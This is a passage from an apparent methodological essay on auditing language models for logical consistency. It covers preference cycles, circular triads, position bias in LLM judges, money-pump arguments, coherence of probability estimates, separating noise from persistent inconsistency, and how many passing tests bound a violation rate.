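Ties cause a related problem. If the model rates A and C as equal, and B and D as equal, the four answers above still contain no cycle of three. But the ties break the preference rule stated at the start of this section, which requires a model that prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C as well. A program that only looks for cycles of three would miss this.

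When comparisons are missing, the auditor should therefore search for cycles of any length. Economists already do this with shopping data, using a rule called the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes testing language models with the same rule. A shopper who buys basket A when they could have afforded basket B reveals a preference for A over B. The rule links these preferences into chains of any length. A shopper violates it if a chain leads from A to B but they bought B when A would have cost less.

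### Counting circular triads

Statisticians call a cycle of three a circular triad. In 1940 Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published a way to count circular triads from the number of comparisons that each option wins. If a triple isn't circular, exactly one of its options beats the other two. An option that wins a comparisons is the best in a(a − 1)/2 triples, one for each pair of options that it beats. With n options, the number of circular triads is therefore

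n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − the sum of a(a − 1)/2 over all options.

The first term is the total number of triples, and the rest subtracts those that aren't circular.

For example, suppose that in the four-option cycle the model also prefers A to C and B to D. Then A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats only D, and D beats only A. The win counts are 2, 2, 1 and 1, so the sum is 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2. There are four triples, so 4 − 2 = 2 of them are circular, namely {A, C, D} and {A, B, D}.

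A model that answers at random produces a circular triad in one out of four triples on average, because three pairwise comparisons have eight possible outcomes and two of them are circular (A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse). A single circular triad may therefore result from random answers rather than a settled preference.

A rate of 25% is also close to the maximum for a long list. A set of n options can contain at most (n³ − n)/24 circular triads if n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 if n is even. For 50 options, the maximum is 5,200 of 19,600 triples, or 26.5%. A model with cycles in 20% of triples is therefore much closer to having no ranking than to having a consistent one, although a reader might take 20% to mean that the model is mostly consistent.

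A model is less likely to pass by luck when the groups are larger. In *Measuring, Evaluating and Improving Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) drew up to 1,000 random groups of K items at a time and reported the share that contained no cycle. A model that answered at random would pass 75% of groups of three but only 11.7% of groups of five, because only 120 of the 1,024 possible sets of answers about five items form a ranking. When models that are now old judged the coherence of summaries in groups of five, their pass rates ranged from 82.5% for GPT-3.5 to 96.2% for Phi-3-medium. When some comparisons are missing, groups of five can also reveal a four-item cycle that groups of three would miss.

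### Language models as judges

Developers often use a language model to judge which of two outputs is better, partly because human judges are expensive. AlpacaEval, a popular framework for this, compares each model with a fixed baseline and ranks the models by how often they win. That ranking makes sense only if the judge's verdicts are transitive.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges of the outputs of three models at a time. GPT-4-Turbo gave non-transitive verdicts on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, depending on which three models it compared, and the rate was highest when all three were similar in quality. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the range was 20.9% to 22.9%, close to the rate that coin tosses would produce.

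Much of this non-transitivity came from position bias, a tendency to favour an output because of where it appears in the prompt. When Xu and colleagues swapped the order of the outputs, at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three verdicts changed on more than 96% of instructions. With GPT-4-Turbo, averaging over both orders produced 17% to 44% fewer non-transitive verdicts than choosing an order at random. But GPT-4-Turbo also produced some cycles on instructions where the order made no difference, so position bias can't be the only cause.

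The choice of baseline therefore affected the rankings. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models using each in turn as the baseline, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. Still, when they averaged the verdicts over all instructions and both orders, they found no cycles among the models' overall win rates.

Position bias can also hide intransitivity. A judge that always picks the output it sees first appears to have a perfect ranking if the auditor always presents A before B, B before C and A before C. If the auditor chooses each order at random, the same judge scores no better than coin flips. A high transitivity score therefore means little unless the auditor varies the order. In the study by Liu and colleagues, Mistral-7B passed the transitivity test on 95.1% of groups of five in the summary task, but gave the same verdict in both orders on only 59.9% of pairs.

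*Who can we trust?* (2026) found that cycle rates differed widely among language models that judged summaries. Its method for combining several judges estimates each judge's reliability, and judges with lower estimated reliability tended to produce more cycles (a correlation of 0.90).

It isn't clear whether reasoning before answering helps. Liu and colleagues asked their models to reason step by step, and transitivity usually got worse. Gemma-2-9B's pass rate on summaries fell from 94.8% to 74.0%. They suspected that the extra text changed the standard of judgement from one comparison to the next. Xu and colleagues also found more non-transitive verdicts with step-by-step reasoning, even though it reduced position bias. But these models weren't trained to reason at length. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested newer models and found that they complied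 better with four axioms of rational choice when their "thinking" mode was on. Transitivity was only one of the four, so the overall score doesn't show how much the thinking mode helps models avoid cycles.

### Rankings of moral wrongs

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, looked for cycles in moral judgements. They used seven kinds of wrong, including physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty, and asked five models which of two short scenarios was morally worse. Comparing every pair takes 21 questions, which they repeated at six levels of severity and in both orders. This gave 12 sets for each model and 60 in total. They took the answers from the probabilities of the first word, with reasoning switched off.

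If the more probable answer counts as the model's choice, even if it is barely more probable, 36 of the 60 sets formed a ranking. That is far better than chance, since deciding each of the 21 pairs of seven items by coin toss would produce a ranking only about 0.24% of the time. When Wasson and colleagues required a probability of at least 0.9 for every choice, only eight sets passed, six of them from GPT-5.2.

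Averaging each model's probabilities over its 12 sets produced a ranking for four of the five models, all with physical harm first and disloyalty last. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. Averaging repeated answers to the same question removes noise, but these averages combined different scenarios and hid real differences in the results. An auditor should look for cycles before averaging across questions.

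### Is an intransitive preference always a mistake?

A cycle in a model's comparisons shows that the model has made an error if the items have a true ranking. For example, if a model says that Dallas has more people than Austin, Austin more than Boston, and Boston more than Dallas, at least one answer is wrong. But a question such as "Which joke is funnier?" may have no true answer. In that case, a cycle shows that no single ranking fits the model's choices, and a further argument is needed to show that the model ought to have one.

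The best-known argument for transitive preferences is the money pump. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and has A. A trader offers them C in exchange for A and a small fee, and they accept because they prefer C. The trader then offers B for C and another fee, and finally A for B and a third fee. They accept each time and end up with A again, having paid three fees. Andrews reports that Chadwick and colleagues showed in 2025 that intransitive language models can be exploited this way.

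One objection, which the philosopher Frederic Schick made in 1986, is that a sensible person would notice what was happening and refuse the next trade. Johan Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz answered in 2020 with a pump that works on people who plan ahead. In outline, the person has A and receives up to three offers, and accepting any of them ends the game:

1. Pay a penny and keep A.
2. Swap A for B.
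3. Swap A for C.

At the third offer, the person would take C, because they prefer it to A. At the second offer, they would expect to end up with C if they refused, so they would take B. At the first offer, they therefore expect to end up with B if they refuse, and they pay a penny because they prefer A to B even at that price. Yet they could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

Defenders of resolute choice, such as Edward McClennen, think that a rational person can do that by making a plan to refuse and sticking to it. This defence seems less useful for a language model that handles each request in a new conversation. The model has no memory of earlier trades, so it can't notice a pattern or keep to a plan, and even the simple pump could work if its preferences are stable. But a money pump also needs something to trade, and a cycle in a model's verdicts about which wrong is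 worse doesn't by itself expose anyone to a loss.

**Incomparable options.** A person may find a nursing job and a teaching job so different that neither seems better, yet the two don't seem exactly equal either. Adding £100 a year to the teaching salary improves that job, but probably doesn't make it better than the nursing job. If an auditor forces a choice between each pair, the person might pick nursing over the better-paid teaching job, the better-paid teaching job over the original one, and the original teaching job over nursing. These choices form a cycle, but only the second expresses a preference, and the other two are arbitrary.

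Forced choice is common in tests of language models. Wasson and colleagues told their models to respond only with a number. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measures completeness by the probability that a model's answer is one of the options offered. A high value shows that the model picks an option, which it may do without having a preference. Letting a model answer "neither" is fairer, but it leaves some pairs without a choice, so the auditor can no longer rely on triples alone.

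Suppose a judge compares three summaries in pairs and prefers whichever is better on at least two of accuracy, clarity and brevity.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

Suppose summary A beats summary B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. A judge that always prefers the summary that wins on two of the three criteria applies a reasonable rule consistently and still produces a cycle. Its verdicts therefore don't identify a best summary. This is the voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century, with criteria in place of voters.

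Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that something similar explains many cycles in language models. They had seven open-weight models compare 50 items in each of four areas: jokes, people to sacrifice in a car accident, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

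The first test was whether each model's choices could come from a single ranking with random errors. If they did, a model that chose A over B and B over C at least half the time each should choose A over C at least as often as it made either of those choices. In nearly all cases, the models broke this condition by more than chance would explain, even with the wording and order held fixed. This condition is stricter than having no cycles. A model that makes the first two choices 90% of the time and the third 80% of the time breaks it, but its majority choices still form a ranking.

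Chawla and colleagues then fitted a statistical model in which each answer comes from one of several rankings, chosen at random. It often predicted new answers better than a single ranking did. The estimated number of rankings varied widely. For Gemma 4 31B, it was one for the accident dilemmas and about three for jokes.

For jokes and moral dilemmas, several rankings might reflect different tastes or values that the model learned from different writers. Such differences don't justify cycles about facts. OLMo 3 7B needed nearly five rankings for city populations, and at most one of them can be right. A good fit also doesn't show that a model contains separate rankings. Chawla and colleagues claim only that it behaves as if it did.

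The philosopher John Broome imagines a man called Maurice who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, and staying at home to visiting Rome. But he chooses mountaineering over staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. These preferences look cyclic. Maurice can reply that his options depend on context, so staying at home when he could visit Rome is a different option from staying at home when he could go mountaineering. If so, there are four options instead of three, and no cycle.

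Someone who gives this reply in an audit is claiming that P doesn't hold, because the three questions aren't about the same three options. The auditor can prevent some of these cases by describing each option fully and keeping the background the same. Andrews suggests giving the model one role, such as weather forecaster, for each batch of questions and testing consistency only within that role.

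But if every difference in context counted as a different option, no one could ever have cyclic preferences. Broome therefore counts two options as different only if the difference could justify preferring one to the other. Cowardice might be such a difference, but the order in which two scenarios appear in a prompt is not. Yet Wasson and colleagues found that reversing the order changed the result in 26 of 30 comparisons, either by changing the ranking or by changing which triples failed. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm went from the worst of the seven wrongs to the second-least bad.

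## What a single failure establishes

One violation can show that at least one of a model's answers is wrong. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The rule is true, so whenever questions are related in the way P describes, their true answers satisfy Q.
2. The questions in this test are related in that way.
3. The auditor has read the answers correctly, and they break Q.
4. The answers come from one model under the same conditions.

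### How the premises can fail

Some rules are only approximately true. Fluri and colleagues checked whether the chess engine Leela gave a position the same rating before and after the move it recommended. The ratings assume the best play from both sides, so playing the best move shouldn't change them. But the result becomes slightly more certain as a game goes on, so small changes are legitimate. They estimated these changes at around 1/N, where N is the number of turns left in the game, and didn't count differences of that size as failures.

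The rule also assumes that the recommended move is the best one. In a position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move, and its estimate of Black's chance of winning fell from 68% to 0% after the move. Fluri and colleagues conclude that at least one estimate was very wrong. But they also call the move a blunder, so Black may have had good chances before it and none after it. In that case, both estimates would be right and the recommendation would be wrong.

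Consistency rules about people can be doubtful too. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo descriptions of criminal defendants and then made each record slightly better or worse. Earlier researchers had used similar descriptions to ask whether a defendant would reoffend. It is possible, if unlikely, that beyond some point an extra crime makes reoffending less likely, so predicting a lower risk for a worse record is not necessarily an error. Fluri and colleagues therefore asked whether the defendant should get bail, because they thought a worse record could never justify a more lenient decision.

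A forecast can also change the outcome. If a widely trusted model predicts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and bring the bank down. If it predicts that the bank will survive, they may leave their money there, and the bank survives. Either forecast would come true once published, so there is no single true answer for the rule to apply to. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't allow for this.

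Even when the rule is sound, the questions may not fit it. Fluri and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase forecasting questions and removed the bad paraphrases by hand. One original question asks whether armed conflict between the United States and China will lead to at least 100 deaths before 2050. An example paraphrase in their paper asks about "no less than 100 casualties". Casualties usually include the wounded, so a careful forecaster would give the second question a higher probability, and the audit would count the difference as an inconsistency. Paleka and colleagues added a check for such cases. Their questions came with detailed conditions for deciding the outcome, and when one question was meant to negate another, a language model rejected the pair if their conditions didn't do so.

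Misread answers also produce false violations. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven models for probabilities and used a program to find the number in each reply. Some replies gave the answer first and then an explanation containing other numbers. Re-reading the replies under a single set of rules changed 125 answers from Claude Haiku 5.5, about 7% of its total, and four from GLM 5.3. Potash checked every change by hand.

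Auditors can also read too much into an answer. In the bail test, Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo's decision moved in the wrong direction in 78 of 1,560 cases. Only ten of these switched between yes and no. The rest included an "undecided" answer, which is weaker evidence of a contradiction.

Finally, the two answers may not come from the same model or the same information. A company can replace the model behind a product between two questions, or a model with web access can retrieve different news the second time. If one version of a model predicts that women will hold more than half of the Senate in 2035 and another version predicts that they won't, one of them is wrong, but neither is inconsistent.

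### What one violation leaves open

A single violation shows that the model can fail, but not how often. If the auditor drew the test at random, it also shows that the violation rate is above zero. In chess, a player in check sometimes has only one legal move, and making it can't change who is winning. The chess engine Leela rates positions on a scale from −1 to 1. Its ratings before and after such forced moves differed by more than 0.5 in about 0.01% of 400,000 tests. Any one of those positions would make an alarming example, even though the failure is very rare.

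A violation also does not show what caused it. When Fluri and colleagues read the replies behind GPT-3.5-turbo's worst negation failures, they found several causes. Sometimes the model misread the question, for example by overlooking the word "not". At other times it reasoned about the question correctly but then reported the probability of the opposite event. The two probabilities look equally contradictory in each case, so an auditor has to read the replies to tell whether the model misunderstood the question or misreported its answer.

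Potash could trace one failure to its cause because the correct answer was available. The question gave figures for 300 batteries from two production lines and asked how likely a randomly chosen battery would be to keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly. DeepSeek V4-Pro answered 67.35%, which is the share of slowly charged batteries in the table that kept their capacity. But most of those batteries came from the line where slow charging worked better, so the figure was too high for a battery chosen at random. DeepSeek's answers to the component questions were all correct and implied 60.5%. An auditor without the table would have known only that the two figures were inconsistent.

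### A lower bound on errors

Violations also put a floor under a model's error rate, without an answer key. Suppose an auditor runs n tests with k questions each, and a share v of the tests are violations. Every violation contains at least one wrong answer, so there are at least vn wrong answers among kn answers in total. The share of wrong answers is therefore at least

vn / kn = v/k.

For negation pairs, k is 2, so at least v/2 of the answers are wrong. The arithmetic can be exact here, because a violating pair contains one wrong answer and a passing pair contains either none or two. If w is the share of pairs in which both answers are wrong, then

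error rate = v/2 + w.

Since w can be anything from 0 to 1 − v, the error rate must lie between v/2 and 1 − v/2. In the study by Li and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B's first-token answers broke one of the two laws in 200 of 480 pairs. So at least 200 of its 960 answers were wrong (20.8%), and at most 760 were (79.2%). With no violations, the range would be 0% to 100%.

The minimum error rate implied by a given violation rate falls as each test includes more answers. A violation rate of 10% implies an error rate of at least 5% for pairs of answers, but only 3.3% for groups of three. But some violations prove more than one error. If exactly one of three labels applies and the model accepts all three, two of its answers are wrong.

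The bound counts an answer once for every test that uses it. If an auditor asks a question once and reuses the answer in 100 tests, each with one new question, a single wrong answer could cause 100 violations. The bound would still hold with the reused answer counted 100 times, for a total of 200, but only one of the 101 answers the model gave would be wrong.

### Models that answer at random

Language models often give different answers to the same question, which affects what a violation refutes. Suppose a model answers each question correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent. It breaks the negation rule when exactly one of its two answers is wrong, which happens in

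2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5%

of pairs. The bound then gives an error rate of at least 4.75%, close to the true 5%. The missing 0.25% comes from pairs in which both answers are wrong.

A violation by this model refutes the claim that it always answers correctly, but not the claim that its usual answers are consistent. If the auditor asks every question three times and takes the majority answer, the error rate falls to about 0.7% and the violation rate to about 1.4%.

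Repeating the questions wouldn't help if the model were always wrong about the same 5% of them. If those questions were scattered at random, the model would fail 9.5% of pairs, the same as a model with an independent 5% chance of getting each question wrong. An auditor who asks each question once can't tell the two models apart.

Majority answers can also make matters worse. Suppose a model ranks three options by picking one of the orders ABC, BCA and CAB at random, each with probability 1/3. Each order is a perfectly good ranking, so the model never contradicts itself if it answers all three comparisons from one draw. But an audit asks the comparisons in separate conversations, and the model draws a new order each time. It then prefers A to B with probability 2/3, because two of the three orders put A first. It also prefers B to C with probability 2/3, and C to A with probability 2/3. The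 probability of a cycle in one direction or the other is

(2/3)³ + (1/3)³ = 8/27 + 1/27 = 1/3.

Rubinstein and Segal (2012), in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, prove that no other mixture of rankings produces cycles more often. A model that answers each comparison by coin toss produces cycles only 25% of the time, so a model that always answers from a ranking can look worse than one that has no rankings. If the auditor repeats each comparison many times and takes the majority answer, the result is almost certainly a cycle.

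Psychologists have met this problem in studies of human choice. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) imagine a student, Jim, who meets his adviser three times a week and each time offers her two places to choose from. She chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each in 20 out of 30 cases. Jim doubts her rationality. But she teaches in a different building on each of the three days and always picks the nearer place. Her three rankings by distance are the three orders above.

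Another student's adviser seems more sensible. He chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. But no mixture of rankings could produce these figures. The first two preferences must hold together at least 80% of the time, and whenever they do, the ranking also puts A over C. In general, if every choice comes from some ranking, then

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

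The left side is 1.1 for this adviser and exactly 1 for Jim's. Regenwetter and colleagues applied this inequality to many sets of choices by people and animals, including some from experiments designed to provoke intransitive behaviour, and found violations no more often than chance would explain. *Risky decision making*, a later study, reports that attempts to repeat Amos Tversky's 1969 experiment on intransitive choice also failed to reproduce the pattern he found.

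In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) criticizes the analysis, drawing attention to its assumption that people sample a preference afresh for each choice. This may not hold for people, who can remember their earlier choices, but it seems more plausible for a language model that answers every question in a new conversation.

A cycle in a model's preferences rules out a single fixed ranking behind all the answers. Each answer could still have come from a ranking, if the ranking changed between answers. To test that, the auditor needs repeated answers and the inequality above. If the questions are about facts, a cycle proves in either case that at least one answer is wrong.

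Fluri and colleagues think it is fair to count a model as inconsistent even if chance alone caused the contradiction, because nobody should rely on such a model when the stakes are high. That makes sense for a user who asks a question once and acts on the answer. But a developer who wants to fix the model needs to know whether its answers change from one sample to the next or stay the same and contradict each other.

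### Separating noise from persistent inconsistency

The simplest control is to repeat a question without changing it. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo four paraphrases of each question, and the highest and lowest probabilities differed by more than 0.2 in about 30% of cases. When they asked one version four times, the difference exceeded 0.2 in 6% of cases. Random variation between repeats therefore explains about a fifth of the large differences. The rest must come from the changes in wording, including any that changed the meaning, such as "casualties".

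This control works for numbers. For free text, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, propose collecting several answers to the original question and several to an altered one. The auditor measures how similar the original answers are to one another and to the answers to the altered question, then shuffles all the answers between the two groups to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. The auditor still has to establish separately that the answers should have stayed the same.

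Potash went further and estimated how much inconsistency remains once the noise has been averaged out. The study tests the law of total probability, which says that the probability of an event is an average of its probabilities under each possible circumstance, weighted by how likely each circumstance is. In one item, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. Some sources are careful and some careless, and the model has to judge which from their past records. According to the figures supplied, there is a 25.8% chance that one source, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the Gazette is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless. The overall chance must therefore be

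0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation and compared the model's direct estimate with the one implied by its other answers. Some items, like this one, gave every number, and others used phrases such as "most sources are careful".

The gap between the two estimates is measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). On this scale, a move from 1% to 2% is about as large as a move from 33% to 50%. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

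To isolate the noise, Potash asked some questions in three wordings, beginning "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". If the gaps for an item are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the model's answers disagree in the same direction in all three wordings. If they are −0.4, 0 and 0.4, the disagreement is probably noise.

The calculation treats each gap as a fixed amount μ for that item plus random noise with variance σ². The spread between wordings estimates σ². Averaging three wordings leaves noise with variance σ²/3, so the squared average gap has an expected value of μ² + σ²/3. Potash subtracted σ²/3, averaged the results over 83 comparisons and took the square root. A model whose answers were noisy but otherwise coherent would score about 0.

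| Model | Average gap | Noise | Persistent inconsistency (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) |

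The columns don't add up because the average gap ignores direction and covers 90 items in one wording, while the last two columns come from the questions with three wordings.

Gemini and GLM have the same average gap and about the same noise, but Gemini's persistent inconsistency is more than twice GLM's. Averaging several of GLM's answers would probably remove much of its inconsistency. Averaging would help less with Gemini, because many of its gaps persist when the wording changes. DeepSeek's answers matched almost perfectly on most items but were persistently incompatible on a few.

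Potash found persistent inconsistency with reasonable confidence in Haiku, Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6.1 Sol had the smallest average gap, but its answers vary so little that even a small inconsistency shows up. Opus is not on this list, but its interval reaches 0.14, so it may be no more coherent than GPT-6.1 Sol.

A fixed correction wouldn't repair the four models, because the gaps differed in size and direction from item to item. Overall, Haiku's direct estimates tended to be slightly higher than its other answers implied, and Gemini's tended to be slightly lower. More reasoning didn't seem to help either, since wordings that led a model to reason for longer didn't make its answers more coherent.

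An auditor also couldn't assume that either the direct or the implied estimate was the wrong one. A gap of 0.5 between them means that their errors add up to at least 0.5, because the truth can't be close to both. Potash needed the correct answers to find that, among items with larger gaps, the implied estimate was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini but only 28% for Haiku.

Two features of the design limit what "persistent" means here. Potash asked each wording only once, so the noise figures combine variation between repeated answers with sensitivity to wording. The three wordings also differ only in how they open. Every question about the plant's chances "if the Gazette is careful" told the model to suppose that it had learned this from a completely reliable check. Introducing the supposition differently might have reduced or increased the inconsistency.

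Whether a failure reflects noise or persistent inconsistency matters for systems that combine many estimates, because averaging reduces only the noise. For example, LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposes an AI system that can average its predictions over possible explanations of the evidence.

### How large a gap should count

Numerical answers need a tolerance because some gaps come only from rounding or noise. Fluri and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo usually gave probabilities in multiples of 5%, and rounding alone can produce gaps of up to 0.05 in some of their checks. Paleka and colleagues give the example of an election model that puts a candidate at 48% in one run and 50% in the next, a difference that doesn't justify discarding the model.

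Their tolerance, as the first section explained, depends on the profit that a bettor could guarantee. For a statement with probability p and its negation with probability q, that profit is

−2 ln( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) ).

This is zero when p and q add up to 1. It is about 0.0001 for probabilities of 50% and 51%, 0.01 for 50% and 60% (the cut-off), and 0.057 for 89% and 1%.

This kind of tolerance is a convention, and Paleka and colleagues say they had to pick some threshold. An auditor can justify the choice better by first measuring repeat noise, as Li and colleagues did for Jev, and then setting the tolerance well above that noise.

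What a violation proves is also less obvious when the answers are forecasts. If a model gives rain a 50% chance and it rains, the forecast wasn't exactly wrong. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1998 theorem by the philosopher James Joyce that helps here. For any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set has a lower Brier score whatever happens. The Brier score adds up the squared distances between a set of probabilities and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0.

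If a forecaster gives a statement a probability of 50% and its negation 60%, lowering each by five points gives 45% and 55%, which add up to 100%. This change lowers the score from 0.610 to 0.605 if the statement is true, and from 0.410 to 0.405 if it is false. In general, when the sum of the two probabilities differs from 1 by d, correcting both equally lowers the score by d²/2. An incoherent forecaster could therefore have done better whether the statement was true or false, but the guaranteed improvement is only 0.005 for a gap of 0.1, compared with 0.08 for a gap of 0.4.

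### Does a language model have to be consistent?

Hofweber and colleagues also discuss the philosophical objection that standards of rationality may not apply to language models, just as they don't apply to toasters. Developers first train a language model to predict text, and that text contains contradictions. A model that has learned the text well should reproduce them, so demanding coherence would mean demanding less accurate predictions. People, by contrast, learn from the world, which contains no contradictions.

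Hofweber and colleagues accept this argument for models that have only learned to predict text. But developers usually train models further, and some of that training rewards truthful answers. A model trained this way has truth as one of its aims, and contradictory answers can't all be true, so the standard of coherence applies to it. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human raters can reward only what they believe to be true, which weakens this reply. They also point out that the two kinds of training conflict. When such a model contradicts itself, it is hard to tell whether the model has failed to be rational or succeeded in learning from contradictory text.

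An auditor of factual answers doesn't have to settle this. If two clocks show different times, at least one is wrong, even though clocks aren't required to be rational. Similarly, the four premises at the start of this section include no claim about what a model ought to believe, or whether it believes anything. The objection is stronger against audits of preferences, where there may be no true answers.

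### Can inconsistent answers be reasonable?

The preface paradox, which the logician David Makinson described in 1965, suggests that even a careful thinker can hold beliefs that can't all be true. An author has checked every claim in a book and believes each one, but knows that long books nearly always contain mistakes and says in the preface that this one surely does too. If the book makes 300 claims, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only about 5%. The author seems reasonable in believing each claim and also in believing that at least one is false.

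A model could do the same in an audit. It might answer 300 questions as well as anyone could, and then answer no when asked whether all 300 answers are correct. The auditor would correctly record a violation, since the 301 answers can't all be right, and the model's last answer makes that nearly explicit. But it doesn't follow that the model should have answered any particular question differently.

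This can happen with as few as three questions. In the earlier example of three lakes of unknown depth, the evidence might leave three orders from deepest to shallowest equally likely: ABC, BCA and CAB. Then A is deeper than B with probability 2/3, as is B than C, but A is deeper than C with probability only 1/3. A model that must answer yes or no to each comparison, and picks the likelier answer, will answer yes, yes, no. These answers violate transitivity, and exactly one of them is wrong whichever order is correct.

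A consistent model would do worse on average. If it answers yes, yes, yes, following the order ABC, it makes no mistakes when that order is correct but two when either of the other orders is. Its average is 1.33 mistakes instead of one, and no other consistent set of answers has a lower average. So a violation proves that the model has made a mistake, but it doesn't prove that consistent answers would have had fewer mistakes on average.

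The conflict comes from forcing uncertain judgements into yes or no. If the auditor asks for probabilities instead, the model can answer 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, which satisfy the inequality Regenwetter and colleagues used, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Negation pairs don't have this problem even with yes/no answers, because two probabilities that add up to 1 can't both be above 50% or both below it.

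## Sample size and error bounds

If a model passes every test in an audit, its violation rate may still be above zero, because the random draw could have missed the tests it fails. Suppose the violation rate is p. Each test then has a probability of 1 − p of passing, and since the auditor draws the tests independently, the probability that all n of them pass is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A model with a violation rate of 1% passes 100 tests in a row about 37% of the time, so 100 passes are weak evidence that the rate is below 1%. It passes 299 in a row slightly less than 5% of the time. After 299 passes, an auditor can therefore rule out a violation rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence.

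For another rate p, the auditor solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the sample size n, which gives ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05.

| Violation rate to rule out | Passes needed at 95% confidence | Passes needed at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more tests, while ruling out an inconsistency rate ten times lower takes ten times as many.

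Solving for p instead of n gives the upper confidence bound, which is the highest violation rate that the sample doesn't rule out. After n passes and no violations, it is 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at 95% confidence. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, the bound is roughly

3/n.

If a model passes all n sampled checks, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate at about 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand proposed the rule in 1983 for medical studies that observed no adverse events, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. The rule slightly overestimates the bound. After 20 passes, for example, it gives 15%, while the exact bound is 13.9%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

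The same arithmetic applies to any test with two outcomes. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies it to published sets of harmful requests. A model that complies with 0.1% of such requests would get a perfect score on a set of 313 requests 73% of the time, and on a set of 520 requests 59% of the time. A perfect score on the paper's largest set, which has 2,100 requests, would give an upper bound of 0.14% on the compliance rate.

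Even a very low bound allows many failures over enough tests. After 29,956 passes, an auditor can rule out a violation rate of 0.01%, but a rate just below that would still produce about 100 violations in a million tests. Small audits will usually miss failures this rare. For example, the chess engine Leela changed its rating of the position by more than 0.5 after about 0.01% of forced moves, and a random sample of 299 forced moves would include none of these cases 97% of the time.

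### What 95% confidence means

The 95% means that, whatever a model's true violation rate is, a bound calculated this way will be at or above that rate in at least 95% of samples. It doesn't mean that a model that has passed 299 tests has a 95% chance of a violation rate below 1%, although Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that people often read confidence intervals that way.

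For example, suppose 100 models take a 299-test audit, and 90 of them have a violation rate of 1% while the other ten never break the rule. All ten consistent models will pass, along with four or five of the others. About 31% of the models that pass therefore have a violation rate of 1%, even though each had less than a 5% chance of passing. If only ten models had a 1% violation rate and 90 were consistent, that share would be about 0.5%. The probability that a passing model is inconsistent therefore depends on how common inconsistent models were before the audit.

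A Bayesian analysis includes this information as a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible violation rates before the audit. The auditor updates the prior with the test results and can then say that the violation rate has a 95% probability of being below some value. But the answer can depend heavily on the prior. Consider three auditors who have all seen 299 passes:

- The first started by treating every violation rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. This auditor is now 95% sure that the rate is below 0.99%, which almost matches the confidence bound. But the prior is strange, since it gave a 50% chance that the model would fail more than half of its tests.
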